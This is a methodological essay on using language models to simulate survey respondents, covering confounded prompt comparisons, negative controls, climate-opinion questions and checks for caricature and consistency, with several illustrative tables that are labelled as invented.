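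Their preferred solution is to describe the experiment in the prompt, telling the model that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 53 to 40 percentage points. That is still very inaccurate, since guessing 50% for every product and price could never be off by more than 50 points.

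The revised instructions also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers' behaviour, which may account for some of the improvement. Jang and colleagues likewise got more accurate results when they asked a model to estimate people's answers than when they asked it to answer as those people.

The explanation helped most when the researchers trained GPT-4o mini further on real survey answers. When the training data included 10,000 irrelevant Amazon purchases, the error was 23.3 points without the explanation and 12.0 points with it in both the training and test prompts.

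### The condition for isolating one variable

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, state formally what a comparison of two prompts requires. Let A be the version of the prompt (0 or 1), L the traits stated in the profile, and X all the traits of the simulated person, including the unstated ones. The edit isolates one variable if

P(X | A = 1, L) = P(X | A = 0, L)

In other words, the model must answer as the same mix of people whichever version it receives. For the simulated shoppers, X would also have to include the shop and the competing prices. If the condition fails, then

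observed difference = effect of the edit + effect of the change in people

Suppose a model answers as residents of the town that may close its main street to cars, and that 30% of drivers and 80% of cyclists support the closure, whoever proposes it. When the prompt says the council proposed it, the model answers as a driver 60% of the time and as a cyclist otherwise, so support is 50%. When the prompt says a cycling club proposed it, the model answers as a driver only 20% of the time, so support is 70%. A researcher would report that the cycling club's backing raises support by 20 points, though it changes no one's opinion.

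Researchers can try to meet the condition by stating more traits, but the added facts must not change how the simulated person decides. Stating the rival's price did change how the simulated person decided about Coca-Cola.

If a researcher runs both versions of a prompt often enough to rule out chance, they can show that the change altered the model's answer. This remains true even if the comparison is confounded, although their explanation for the effect may be wrong. To show that the same change would alter people's opinions, they need an experiment with people or good evidence that the simulation predicts the results of such experiments. An unconfounded comparison isn't enough, because the model may still respond differently from people.

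### Checking whether the simulated person has changed

Nobody can observe all the traits a model has implicitly given a simulated person, so Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask about traits that the edit could not have changed in a real person. Epidemiologists call these negative controls.

In the survey experiment, the profiles gave only an age and a sex. One version of the prompt said that many people want border security to be a top concern. The other said that immigrants contribute to the economy and that enforcement should be a lower priority than reform. The main question was whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority. In separate branches of the conversation, the researchers asked about the simulated person's race, citizenship, party and ideology.

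The simulated respondents' answers to control questions about race and party differed between the two versions of the immigration statement, most of all in Gemma-3-4B, the smallest of the six models tested. A sentence about immigration can't change a reader's race and should hardly affect their party, so the two statements had produced different groups of respondents. Part of the difference in their views on immigration may have come from who they were.

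The researchers measured the change with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If 40% of the simulated people are Republicans in one version and 55% in the other, and the rest are Democrats, the distance is 0.15. With the 30 runs per version that most models received, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.10 for an evenly split yes-or-no trait. Running the same version twice would show how much of the distance is noise.

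Some of the control questions were also less suitable than race. They asked about the priority of other issues, such as health care and climate change, and a real person might answer these differently after reading an argument about immigration.

To reduce the differences, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated person about further traits under both versions, picked one of the answers at random and wrote it into both profiles. Adding region, income, education and marital status increased the differences in several models, while adding religion and questions closely related to immigration reduced them. The measured effect of the two statements changed over the first few rounds and then settled.

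A standard demographic profile therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. But using the closely related questions is also risky. One of them was whether America's borders are currently secure, and a profile that includes the answer nearly reveals the person's view on immigration, the same circularity problem found in simulated climate opinion. Including the answer also makes the statements less able to change that view, so the adjustment could remove a real effect along with a false one.

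### Editing one message in a conversation

In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,821 Reddit conversations about three families of AI models and hid one user's last comment in each. GPT-5.2 then predicted whether that user would be negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1) about the AI model under discussion, and its predictions averaged 0.179. The researchers rewrote only the last message another user had sent to the simulated user, in four ways, and repeated the prediction.

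| Revision | Content of the new message | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same points in other words | −0.007 |
| Explain | Explanations that address the user's concerns | +0.031 |
| Add | New arguments in favour of the AI model | +0.080 |
| Meme | A persuasive reply as a captioned picture | +0.088 |

Zhang and colleagues also express the last figure as a 49.3% increase, a large percentage because the starting average was close to zero. The change is the same as about 9 in 100 users moving up one step, from negative to neutral or from neutral to positive. In another 300 conversations, about nuclear energy, paraphrasing again had almost no effect (−0.003), while adding arguments shifted the average by 0.063 and memes by 0.054.

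The size of the shift depended heavily on which model made the predictions. In the conversations about Anthropic's Claude, new arguments moved the average by 0.079 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the predictions and by 0.302 when Qwen3.5-Plus did.

The tiny effect of paraphrasing suggests that wording alone didn't drive the averages. Individual predictions were less stable, and 7% to 8% of the predicted stances differed when the researchers regenerated the paraphrases with other settings or instructions. If a predicted stance changes when someone rewords a message in a single conversation, the change may be noise.

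The larger shifts show that the model's answers responded to persuasion, as the prompts encouraged. The instructions for adding arguments called for a message that would persuade the user, and the prediction prompt included an instruction to consider how the discussion might influence the user. Real users might have changed their minds too, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this and say that their results are not evidence of real opinion change.

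The results also don't show that the arguments themselves were responsible. The original messages tended to be very positive or very negative in tone, and about 80% of the rewritten messages with new arguments were closer to the middle. A calmer tone could explain part of the shift. In a better-controlled comparison, the researchers kept a meme's caption and replaced the picture with a plain white background. With the picture, 23.1% of negative or neutral users became more favourable, compared with 21.6% without it. For one of the three AI families, the white background worked better. The researchers conclude that the pictures matter, but most of the effect came from the words.

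### Climate messages that real people had also seen

To test claims about people, researchers need experiments in which real participants received the same messages as the simulated ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received either no intervention or one of 11, such as reading a statement about scientific consensus or writing a letter from their future self. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action. The measure of action was a web task through which participants could have up to eight trees planted.

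Li and Ji had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answer as each participant. The profiles covered demographics, possessions, political orientation and the share of climate scientists the person believed to agree on human-caused climate change. If the real participant had received an intervention, the prompt included its text. The researchers measured two kinds of error on a scale from 0 to 100. The error in answers is the average distance between a simulated person's answer and the real person's. The error in effects is the distance between the simulated and real values of

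effect = average answer with the intervention − average answer without it

The language models' answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points, slightly more than the 23.0 and 23.7 points for two simple regressions. The language models' estimates of effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. Checking only the answers would have made the language models look nearly as good as the regressions.

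The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the researchers fitted the regressions to real answers from people who received each intervention. The effects measured in people are also noisy, since the average country had only about 80 participants per condition. This noise increases the measured error of both the language models and the regressions, and weakens any correlation with that error. It may partly explain why the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10 across countries.

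The choice of prompt provides stronger evidence. Li and Ji compared several prompts on participants who had received no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. The most accurate prompt included the real answers of six similar people. When they used that prompt to estimate the effects of interventions, the error grew in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error for the action outcome rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

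One possible reason is that the six people used as examples came from the same experimental condition as the person being simulated. The prompts with and without an intervention therefore contained different examples as well as different messages.

A different prompt had the model infer the person's values and sense of responsibility before answering. It reduced the error in effects in 8 of 9 combinations but didn't consistently improve the answers. Li and Ji repeated the comparison with two more climate experiments, one with 5,948 participants in 12 countries and one with 14,837 in 27.

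| Prompt | Answers, 12 countries | Effects, 12 countries | Answers, 27 countries | Effects, 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 28.07 | 26.52 | 10.74 | 3.20 |
| Profile and similar people's answers | 21.09 | 19.28 | 10.73 | 3.22 |
| Profile and inferred values | 29.70 | 4.31 | 11.51 | 2.91 |

In both experiments, the prompt that gave the least accurate answers also gave the most accurate estimates of effects. The differences in the 27-country experiment are small. In the 12-country experiment, the similar people's answers improved both measures compared with the profile alone, so better answers don't always come with worse estimates of effects. Still, the accuracy of a prompt's answers is a poor guide to choosing one for estimating effects. All three models were small and are now old, so newer ones may have smaller errors.

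### Removing or reversing the message

Li and Ji also used counterfactual prompts to find out what the simulated effects depended on. They kept the profiles fixed and edited three of the interventions in three ways. One edit only reworded the text, another removed its persuasive content, and the third reversed its argument.

In the original consensus message, 99% of expert climate scientists agree that climate change is happening, "mainly because of human activity". This ending became "while its causes are still under study" in the version without persuasive content, and "mainly because of natural cyclical processes" in the reversed version. The first of these edits removes the claim about human activity, but it also casts doubt on the cause. It is hard to write an edit that removes one idea without suggesting another.

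GPT-4o mini overestimated how much the original messages would change attitudes. Reversing the consensus message lowered its estimate of the effect on belief by 4.49 points and on policy support by 3.71. Reversing a message about growing public concern lowered the estimates by 2.37 and 2.15 points. The simulated attitudes generally followed the direction of the argument.

Simulated action did not change as expected if the model were responding to the argument. For the consensus message, the result for action changed by −0.36 points after rewording, +3.46 after the researchers removed the persuasive content and −1.27 after they reversed it. Reversing the argument should have had a larger effect than removing it, and in the same direction.

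The models also linked attitudes and action too closely. Among real participants, the correlation between belief and action was 0.11. In GPT-4o mini's answers, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 when the model was asked to infer values first, even though that second prompt gave the most accurate effects overall. Li and Ji tried telling the model that behaviour often changes less, or more slowly, than opinions. This reduced the error for action by 2.06 points for the consensus message but increased it by 8.05 for the letter from a future self.

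The reversed version of that letter says that the effects of climate change will unfold "regardless of individual choices", which is close to saying that people cannot control it. No human participants read any of the edited texts, so the tests show how the model's answers depend on the argument but not how people would react to it.

### Comparing a simulation with a guess of no effect

A simulated effect that matches a human one may still be weak evidence that the model responds as people do. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments with messages about climate norms, meaning what other people think should be done. One experiment had 4,003 American participants, and the treatment group learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The other gave similar national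 figures to people in 11 countries who already believed in climate change.

The researchers built each profile from a participant's answers before the message, and had the model answer both with and without it. They counted a simulated effect as a match if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human effect lay within 0.10 standard deviations of zero. They also worked out whether a fixed guess of no effect would pass the same test. It does if

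|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error < 0.10

For the American message's effect on people's intentions to speak out, this is 0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.053, so the guess passes. The table also includes a slope for each experiment, showing how the effect varied with how far people had misjudged others' views.

| Effect on intentions | People | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Did the model pass? | Value for a guess of no effect |
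|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, average | 0.007 | 0.028 | Yes | 0.053 |
| United States, slope | −0.016 | −0.002 | Yes | 0.061 |
| 11 countries, average | 0.031 | 0.040 | Yes | 0.080 |
| 11 countries, slope | 0.036 | −0.032 | No | 0.085 |

Sonnet passed three of the four tests, while a guess of no effect passed all four. Two open models, Qwen and Gemma, predicted that the American message would slightly weaken people's intentions, and they also passed that test. The human effects were so small that these tests could not distinguish a model that responds like people from one that doesn't respond at all.

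The American message did change what participants believed about other people's views, by 0.351 standard deviations, but the change in the simulation was only 0.065. Sonnet's answers matched the human ones where the message had little effect, but greatly understated the effect where it was larger. Shao and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

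Sonnet did respond to the message. People who had underestimated others' support the most raised their estimates the most, and Sonnet's answers showed the same pattern at nearly the same strength (a slope of −0.162, compared with −0.182 for people). Someone who looked only at that pattern would have judged the simulation a success.

Shao and colleagues found better evidence for simulation in an archive of GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments. Predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.81 across 156 comparisons. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 matched 58 of the human effects, but a guess of no effect also matched 42 of those. GPT-4 matched 16 effects that this guess missed, while a simulation that ignored the messages would have matched only one or two of them by chance. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained information about which messages work.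 The predicted sizes can still be wrong despite the high correlation, and Gui and Toubia cite earlier work in which GPT-4 systematically overstated effects.

A climate group could reasonably use a simulation to narrow twenty draft messages down to five, then test those five on people. Li and Ji recommend this kind of screening when nobody has yet measured the real effects. The group can also use the human results to check the simulation's accuracy, if the experiment is large enough. With a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, even a perfect simulation, run independently, could pass only if the human experiment had at least about 540 participants in each of two groups.

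## Asking a model whether people can control climate change

Someone who says people can't control climate change may mean that the planet would keep warming whatever anyone did. Or they may mean that people could stop the warming but won't, or that they object to the methods that would work. A language model can express any of these opinions, and a researcher who asks one broad question can't tell which one the answer reflects.

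The question therefore has a physical part, a forecast and a value judgment. Separating them makes it easier to write the prompts and to distinguish factual errors from opinions that an informed person could hold.

### The physics, the forecast and the choice of means

The physical part concerns what would happen to the temperature if emissions stopped. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, found in its 2021 report on the physical science that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Its best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds nearly 0.02°C.

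If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the oceans would keep warming for a while because of the gas already in the air. But the oceans and plants would also keep absorbing that gas, and the two effects on temperature would nearly cancel. The IPCC judged that the temperature would probably change by less than 0.3°C over the following 50 years. People can therefore limit warming and more or less stop it. To reverse it, they would have to take more carbon dioxide out of the air than they put in, and even then sea level would take centuries or longer to fall.

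The forecast is about whether people will act. In March 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 American adults, and 62% said that countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, nine points more than four years earlier. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that the figure for Democrats had risen by 18 points to 69%, although 87% of them wanted more American climate policy. Pessimism about what countries will do is different from doubt about the science, and a model that does not separate the two will attribute the pessimism to the wrong people.

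Survey questions can also confuse what is physically possible with what is politically possible. In Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), only 17% of respondents were very optimistic that humans "will be able to prevent" the most damaging effects of climate change. The others could have been doubting either kind of possibility.

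The value judgment is about which methods are acceptable. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting more sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. The IPCC found that it could offset some warming but would affect regions unevenly and would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether to try it and who should decide. People also disagree about more familiar methods. According to the University of Chicago's *Americans’ Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change*, 80% of Republicans aged 60 or over support expanding oil and gas production, compared with 39% of those under 30.

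### A survey question with five answers

Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities included a question on this subject in *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2018). Respondents choose the statement closest to their view:

- "Global warming isn't happening."
- "Humans can't reduce global warming, even if it is happening."
- "Humans could reduce global warming, but", followed by "people aren't willing to change their behavior, so we're not going to."
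- The same opening, followed by "it's unclear at this point whether we will do what's needed."
- "Humans can reduce global warming, and we are going to do so successfully."

The next table gives each statement a short name and separates its physical claim from its forecast. The percentages for "won't" and "unclear" come from Climate Access' *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2018), a summary of the March 2018 survey. The figure for "will" comes from EcoWatch's *Americans Increasingly Certain About Climate Change, But Uncertain It Will Be Stopped*. The remaining 23% covers the other two statements and anyone who gave no answer.

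| Short name | Can people reduce warming? | Will they? | March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not happening | Nothing to reduce | Nothing to reduce | 23%, with "can't" |
| Can't | No | No | Included above |
| Won't | Yes | No | 22% |
| Unclear | Yes | Uncertain | 49% |
| Will | Yes | Yes | 6% |

77% of Americans chose a statement that people could reduce warming, and they disagreed only about whether it would happen. A headline that just 6% thought humans would succeed would be correct, but it could easily suggest that the rest thought it was impossible.

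The question has weaknesses that also affect any simulation of it. "Reduce global warming" could mean slowing it or lowering the temperature. Someone who thinks governments or oil companies are the obstacle has no suitable option, because the "won't" option attributes failure to people's unwillingness to change their behaviour. None of the statements concerns the choice of methods, so a researcher interested in geoengineering needs a separate question.

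The percentages are also more than eight years old. The sections on personal agency in the 2025 and 2026 editions of *Climate Change in the American Mind* cover different questions. In May 2025, 16% of Americans agreed it was already too late to do anything about global warming, 60% disagreed and 18% didn't know. In April 2026, 68% thought global warming was happening and 16% thought it wasn't. The 2018 shares for "won't", "unclear" and "will" are a weak benchmark for a model tested today, given how much the answers to Pew's forecast question changed in four years.

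### Starting with the default answer

A researcher can begin by giving the model the question and the five statements with no profile, in a new conversation each time. The researcher should change the order of the statements between runs, in case the model tends to choose a statement because of its place in the list. Some models may reply that they have no personal views. The researcher should count these replies separately, because asking again until the model chooses would hide how often it declines.

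One model's default answer is little help in predicting another's. Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, compared several models' answer distributions with those of each country in the People's Climate Vote 2024, an international survey by the United Nations Development Programme and the University of Oxford. They also used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying attitudes that could explain why certain answers go together.

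They found no significant bias towards particular demographic groups, but the models' answers covered a wide range of opinions, and some were far from the majority human view. The absence of demographic bias is therefore only limited reassurance, because an answer can differ equally from the views of every group.

### Changing one line of the profile

The researcher can then add a short profile, such as "You are a 52-year-old electrician who lives in Ohio", and compare it with copies that also include "You are a Republican" or "You are a Democrat". The comparison may be confounded, because naming a party can also change what the profile implies about the electrician's religion or news sources. A line such as "You doubt that global warming is happening" would be worse, because it nearly determines the answer.

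To study reactions to climate messages, Draelants (2026), in *The Qualitative Laboratory*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash play four Americans and gave each of them four arguments for banning sales of new petrol cars by 2035. One character was Frank, a conservative craftsman in rural Texas. The national security argument was that electric cars would end dependence on oil from "unstable regimes". Campaigners often use this kind of argument to reach conservatives, but Frank rejected it as more government control. Draelants considers his response counter-intuitive and hypothesises from it that distrust of government can outweigh patriotism.

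The profile makes the answer much less surprising. It describes Frank as "deeply suspicious of the federal government". He sees climate change as a pretext for controlling people's lives and considers it patriotic to defend the fossil fuel industry. A researcher could test which of these lines produced the rejection by removing them one at a time and running each version repeatedly. Draelants ran each combination of character and argument once.

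To test whether the model was only repeating its prompt, Draelants asked the same characters about a compulsory school course on climate justice. Frank called it indoctrination and a "woke agenda" that threatened parental rights. This is consistent with his earlier answers, but the model was given the same profile both times, and one of the four messages about the course already contained the words "woke" and "parental rights".

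The questions also differed between characters. Kevin, a factory worker, gave a fairly measured critique when asked for the strengths and weaknesses of a message. When asked in a chattier style whether the message made him want to say "give me a break", he complained that the rich wanted the poor to make all the effort. Draelants thought the second answer more authentic and used questions in each character's own style for the main experiment. Some of the differences between Frank and Kevin may therefore come from the questions.

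Readers can raise these objections because Draelants published the profiles and messages in full, along with the 16 answers from the main experiment. The paper sensibly presents the answers only as hypotheses to test on people. One answer from a profile that almost spells out the objection is very weak evidence that real conservatives dislike the security argument, though many may well dislike it.

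### Stating a worldview

A profile can also state a worldview without mentioning climate. Cultural Theory, associated with the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, distinguishes four worldviews. Their meanings in this table follow *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Wan, 2025), and the added sentences are invented for this example.

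| Worldview | Meaning | Sentence added to the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Authority, order and clear roles keep society stable | "You believe society works best when the people in charge set the rules and everyone follows them." |
| Egalitarian | Society should reduce inequality and protect vulnerable people | "You believe society should share wealth and power much more equally." |
| Individualist | People should compete, decide for themselves and take responsibility | "You believe people should make their own choices and live with the results." |
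| Fatalist | People have little power over events and have to accept them | "You believe people can do little about most of what happens to them." |

Li, Li and Wan gave 28 models a questionnaire of 640 statements about society in general, without assigning them a profile. In the nine models they report in most detail, agreement with egalitarian statements averaged more than 4.2 on a five-point scale. Fatalist statements had the lowest ratings, averaging below the midpoint of 3 in most of the nine models. If this pattern holds for climate questions, a researcher who relies on default answers will seldom see the opinion that people can't reduce warming.

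The fatalist sentence implies the answer "can't", because a person who can do little about most things can presumably do little about the climate. A model that gives this answer has made a simple inference, and real fatalists may answer differently. The egalitarian and individualist sentences are more informative because neither implies a particular answer.

The same study gives a reason to keep the runs separate. The models' ratings shifted when a prompt included how many other participants had agreed with them, especially for individualist and fatalist statements. Showing a model its earlier answers, or anyone's reaction to them, changes the question it is answering.

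### Reading 200 runs of each prompt

The results below are invented and describe an imaginary model that answered each prompt 200 times. The worldview sentences were added to the electrician's profile, with no political party given.

| Prompt | Not happening | Can't | Won't | Unclear | Will | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0 | 0 | 6 | 182 | 8 | 4 |
| Electrician | 0 | 2 | 31 | 165 | 2 | 0 |
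| Electrician, Republican | 9 | 38 | 74 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Electrician, Democrat | 0 | 0 | 22 | 171 | 7 | 0 |
| Hierarchical | 0 | 5 | 40 | 150 | 5 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | 0 | 88 | 110 | 2 | 0 |
| Individualist | 2 | 14 | 43 | 126 | 15 | 0 |
| Fatalist | 0 | 121 | 67 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

With no profile, the model never chose "can't", but with the fatalist sentence it did so 121 times. Adding the egalitarian sentence to the electrician's profile raised the count for "won't" from 31 to 88, while "can't" fell from 2 to 0. The model more often predicted that people would not reduce warming, but was no more likely to deny that they could. Asking only whether people "can control" the climate would not have revealed this difference.

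The "can't" column adds up to 180 of 1,600 answers, or 11%, which would look believable in a poll. Without the fatalist prompt, it would be 59 of 1,400, or 4%. Both figures depend on which prompts the researcher wrote.

The zero in the first row doesn't mean that the model will never give that answer. If an answer has probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing it in 200 runs is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this chance at 5% gives

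p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

If the true rate of "can't" answers were 1.5%, 200 runs would produce none about one time in twenty. At that rate, a chatbot that answered the question a million times would still say people can't control climate change about 15,000 times. When no run produces an answer, the upper limit on its rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. A researcher would need about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer whose rate is 0.5%.

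This limit applies only to that combination of prompt, model version and settings. At a temperature of 0, the runs are nearly identical, so 200 of them may provide little more information than one.

### Asking for the opposing case

The researcher can also skip the profile and ask for an argument: "Make the strongest honest case that people cannot reduce global warming." The reply shows which arguments the model can produce. It doesn't represent any kind of person, so the researcher should not count it among the simulated respondents.

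A typical reply could combine several kinds of claim. The claim that current warming is natural is false. The claim that temperatures would climb for centuries after carbon dioxide emissions stopped contradicts the IPCC's estimate, although sea level would keep rising. The claim that large countries will never cooperate is a forecast, and the claim that the cost would be too high is partly a value judgment. Sorting the claims this way takes a few minutes and shows how much of the case depends on physics.

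The optimistic case is worth asking for too. In 2018, "will" was the least popular of the three statements in which people could reduce warming, at 6%, and the imaginary model chose it in 4% of its default answers. A researcher who looks for opposing opinions only among people who doubt or deny the science would overlook this opinion.

### Saving the record

The record needs the same fields as the earlier one for the main-street question, plus a few specific to this survey item. This is an invented extract for one run.

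| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changed element | Fatalist sentence added to the electrician's profile |
| Run | 43 of 200, in a new conversation |
| Order shown | A unclear, B not happening, C will, D can't, E won't |
| Raw answer | "D" |
| Recorded answer | Can't |
| Human comparison | National figures from March 2018; none for fatalists |
| Evidence | The physical claim contradicts the IPCC's 2021 findings |

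The order of the options changes between runs, so the raw answer "D" can't be interpreted without the list the model saw. The entry on evidence is unusual for a survey record, but it keeps the correction with the opinion if someone copies the row elsewhere.

### Checking for caricature

A single-letter answer can't show whether the simulated person is a caricature whose answers exaggerate the traits named in the profile, so the researcher also has to ask for a few sentences of explanation.

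*Simulating Climate Change Discussion with Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that measured this with GPT-4, in December 2023. The researchers were designing an exercise in which high school students would practise talking about climate change with simulated people. They used 32 personas, each with one trait, such as "high-income", "conservative" or "doubtful", and collected 11,850 short answers about the environment, climate change and its solutions.

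They divided caricature into two parts. Individuation is how easily a classifier, a program trained to sort texts, can tell a persona's answers from those of "an individual" with no stated trait. Exaggeration, scored from 0 to 1, is how close an answer is in meaning to words typical of the persona rather than words typical of the issue. A wealthy persona who described "the sprawling acres of my vast estate" scored 0.38 for exaggeration, while one who recommended carbon capture and electric transport scored 0.07. Individuation alone isn't a fault, since a conservative persona should differ from the default, but it becomes a problem when the answers are mainly about the persona.

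Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced varied opinions on the effects of climate change and its solutions, but could exaggerate personas based on political affiliation, gender and level of concern. The prompt may have encouraged this by giving the model one trait and asking for the first images that came to mind, which left little besides that trait to write about. GPT-4 is also obsolete, so the study's measures are now more useful than its results.

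Two invented explanations from the fatalist electrician show what to look for. The first, "What will be will be. I learned long ago to let life happen to me," only restates the profile. The second, "China and America will keep burning coal and oil whatever I do, so I don't see the temperature coming down," is about the climate, but it doesn't match the chosen answer. Someone who reasons this way is making a forecast and should probably have chosen "won't".

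### Two checks that need little human data

To treat the answers as estimates of what groups think, a researcher needs to compare them with human data, which is expensive. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two cheaper checks to run first. If a simulation fails them, the full comparison may not be worth the cost.

The first check is logical consistency. If simulated men rate something 2 on average and simulated women rate it 4, the model's average person can't rate it 5. For two groups, the average must satisfy

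average = q × men + (1 − q) × women

for some q between 0 and 1. The weak version of the test allows q to differ from one item to the next. The strong version requires one q to fit every item on a topic, as it would if the average described a single population.

Neumann and colleagues had models rate on a six-point scale how harmful various claims were to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as an average person. They report results for six models on four divisive topics, with four wordings of the average-person prompt, for a total of 96 combinations. Only 12 combinations were compatible with the average person's rating falling between the men's and women's ratings on at least 80% of claims. A single value of q fitted 19 of the combinations. A chat model's default character isn't an average of anyone, which makes these failures less surprising, but they are still a good reason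 not to describe its answers as typical.

The second check compares the gaps between groups with what people who know the subject expect. Men and women should differ on abortion but hardly at all on obvious facts such as "A circle is round". None of the nine models met both expectations. GPT-5-mini's gap between men and women was about the same size on both, at 0.11 points on the obvious facts and −0.10 on abortion.

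The researchers also compared the gaps with a small human survey that included claims about weather and climate. Three versions of GPT-3.5 overstated the difference between women and men on these claims by roughly a point. The other six models had no statistically significant error, which is mildly encouraging. But the test could miss quite large errors, since Mistral's estimated error of −0.68 was not significant.

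Both checks can be adapted to the climate question. In the invented results, the Republican and Democratic electricians take the place of men and women, and the electrician with no stated party serves as the average. For all five statements, the average falls between the two parties. A mixture of 10% Republican and 90% Democratic answers would give counts of 1, 4, 27, 162 and 6. The counts for the electrician with no stated party were 0, 2, 31, 165 and 2, and the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

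The imaginary model therefore passes even the strong version, if independents are left aside. But its unlabelled electrician answers like a group that is 90% Democratic, in a state that has voted Republican in three consecutive presidential elections. Neumann and colleagues found a similar result in Llama 3, whose average person gave almost the same answers as the men on illegal immigration. The value of q is therefore worth checking, as well as whether one exists.

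For the second check, the researcher should write down expectations before running anything. For example, Republicans should choose "not happening" more often than Democrats, and moving the electrician from Ohio to Indiana should change almost nothing. A model that does well on one check may not do well on the other. After Neumann and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on human ratings, it met every expectation about group differences, but its score on the weak consistency test fell from 44% to 19%.

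### Whether asking for denial creates false balance

Someone could object that this procedure invites false balance, a term from journalism for giving a poorly supported view the same standing as a well-supported one. The researcher prompts a model to deny that people can reduce warming, then prints the denial in a table beside the other answers, in the same type and at the same length.

The concern is reasonable, because many people already overestimate how much scientists disagree. The 2026 edition of *Climate Change in the American Mind* cites reviews in which 90% to 100% of climate scientists were convinced that human-caused warming is happening. Only 54% of Americans knew that most scientists think warming is happening, and 25% believed there was a lot of disagreement. Giving each side an equally long paragraph could easily increase that 25%.

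The usual reply is that showing a view is different from endorsing it, provided that the reader also learns what the evidence is and how many people hold the view. Teachers and campaigners need to know what doubters are likely to say, and Nguyen and colleagues included doubtful and dismissive people among the personas they tested for their exercise. The reply is convincing if the researcher meets both conditions, which is easier when the parts of the question are separated. "Not happening" and "can't" contradict the evidence and need a correction. "Won't" and "unclear" are forecasts that a climate scientist could hold, so correcting them would mislead readers. Views on solar geoengineering need the physical facts beside them, but no verdict on who is right.

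The 121 "can't" answers from the fatalist prompt don't show how many people hold that view, because only a survey of people can measure that. A note on the opinion that it is too late to act could read, "In May 2025, 16% of Americans agreed with this. The IPCC's findings indicate that warming would roughly stop if carbon dioxide emissions did."

The reply is weaker when the prompt directly asks for an opposing case, because the result is a persuasive text. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who used an opinionated model shifted towards the opinions it expressed. Readers may also see the text without its accompanying table and notes. Researchers who publish such an argument can reduce this risk by putting corrections between its sentences, where they are harder to separate from the argument than in a footnote.

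## How much of the range of opinion a model will express

The imaginary model in the climate example never answered "can't" without a profile, but it gave that answer 121 times when the profile included a fatalist sentence. Researchers have tested real models for the same effect on hundreds of questions. Some changes to a prompt bring out many opinions missing from the default answer, while others that seem promising have almost no effect.

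### Adding detail to the simulated person

Researchers who want more varied opinions often write longer profiles and have the simulated people talk to one another. If they do both at once, they can't tell which change helped. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) separated the two effects with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two sets of conditions. Yao asked seven models 100 questions from real chatbot conversations, such as "What's wrong with capitalism?"

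The first set of conditions varied how detailed the profiles were. Four conditions described the same 20 people at different levels of detail, and a fifth used no profile.

| Level | Text given to the model |
|---|---|
| None | "You are a helpful assistant" |
| Role | An occupation, such as elementary school teacher |
| Basic | Name, age, race, gender, occupation and location |
| Mid | The same, plus education, income, marital status, religion and politics |
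| Pro | The same, plus a life story of about 150 words |

The second set varied the form of interaction. Each simulated person either answered once, answered and then received two neutral follow-up questions, or joined a three-round discussion with four others.

To count opinions, Yao had another model split each response into statements that someone could agree or disagree with. It left out plain facts, practical advice and remarks such as "I agree with your point". Yao checked 398 of the extracted statements and accepted 98.2% of them. Software then converted each statement into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that statements with similar meanings point in similar directions. The main measure of variety is the average distance between all pairs of opinions, where

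distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Two statements with the same vector have a distance of 0. Yao also grouped similar opinions into clusters and counted the clusters, using random samples of equal size because a longer text contains more clusters.

These are the average distances when each person answered once.

| Model | None | Role | Basic | Mid | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.702 |
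| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.597 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
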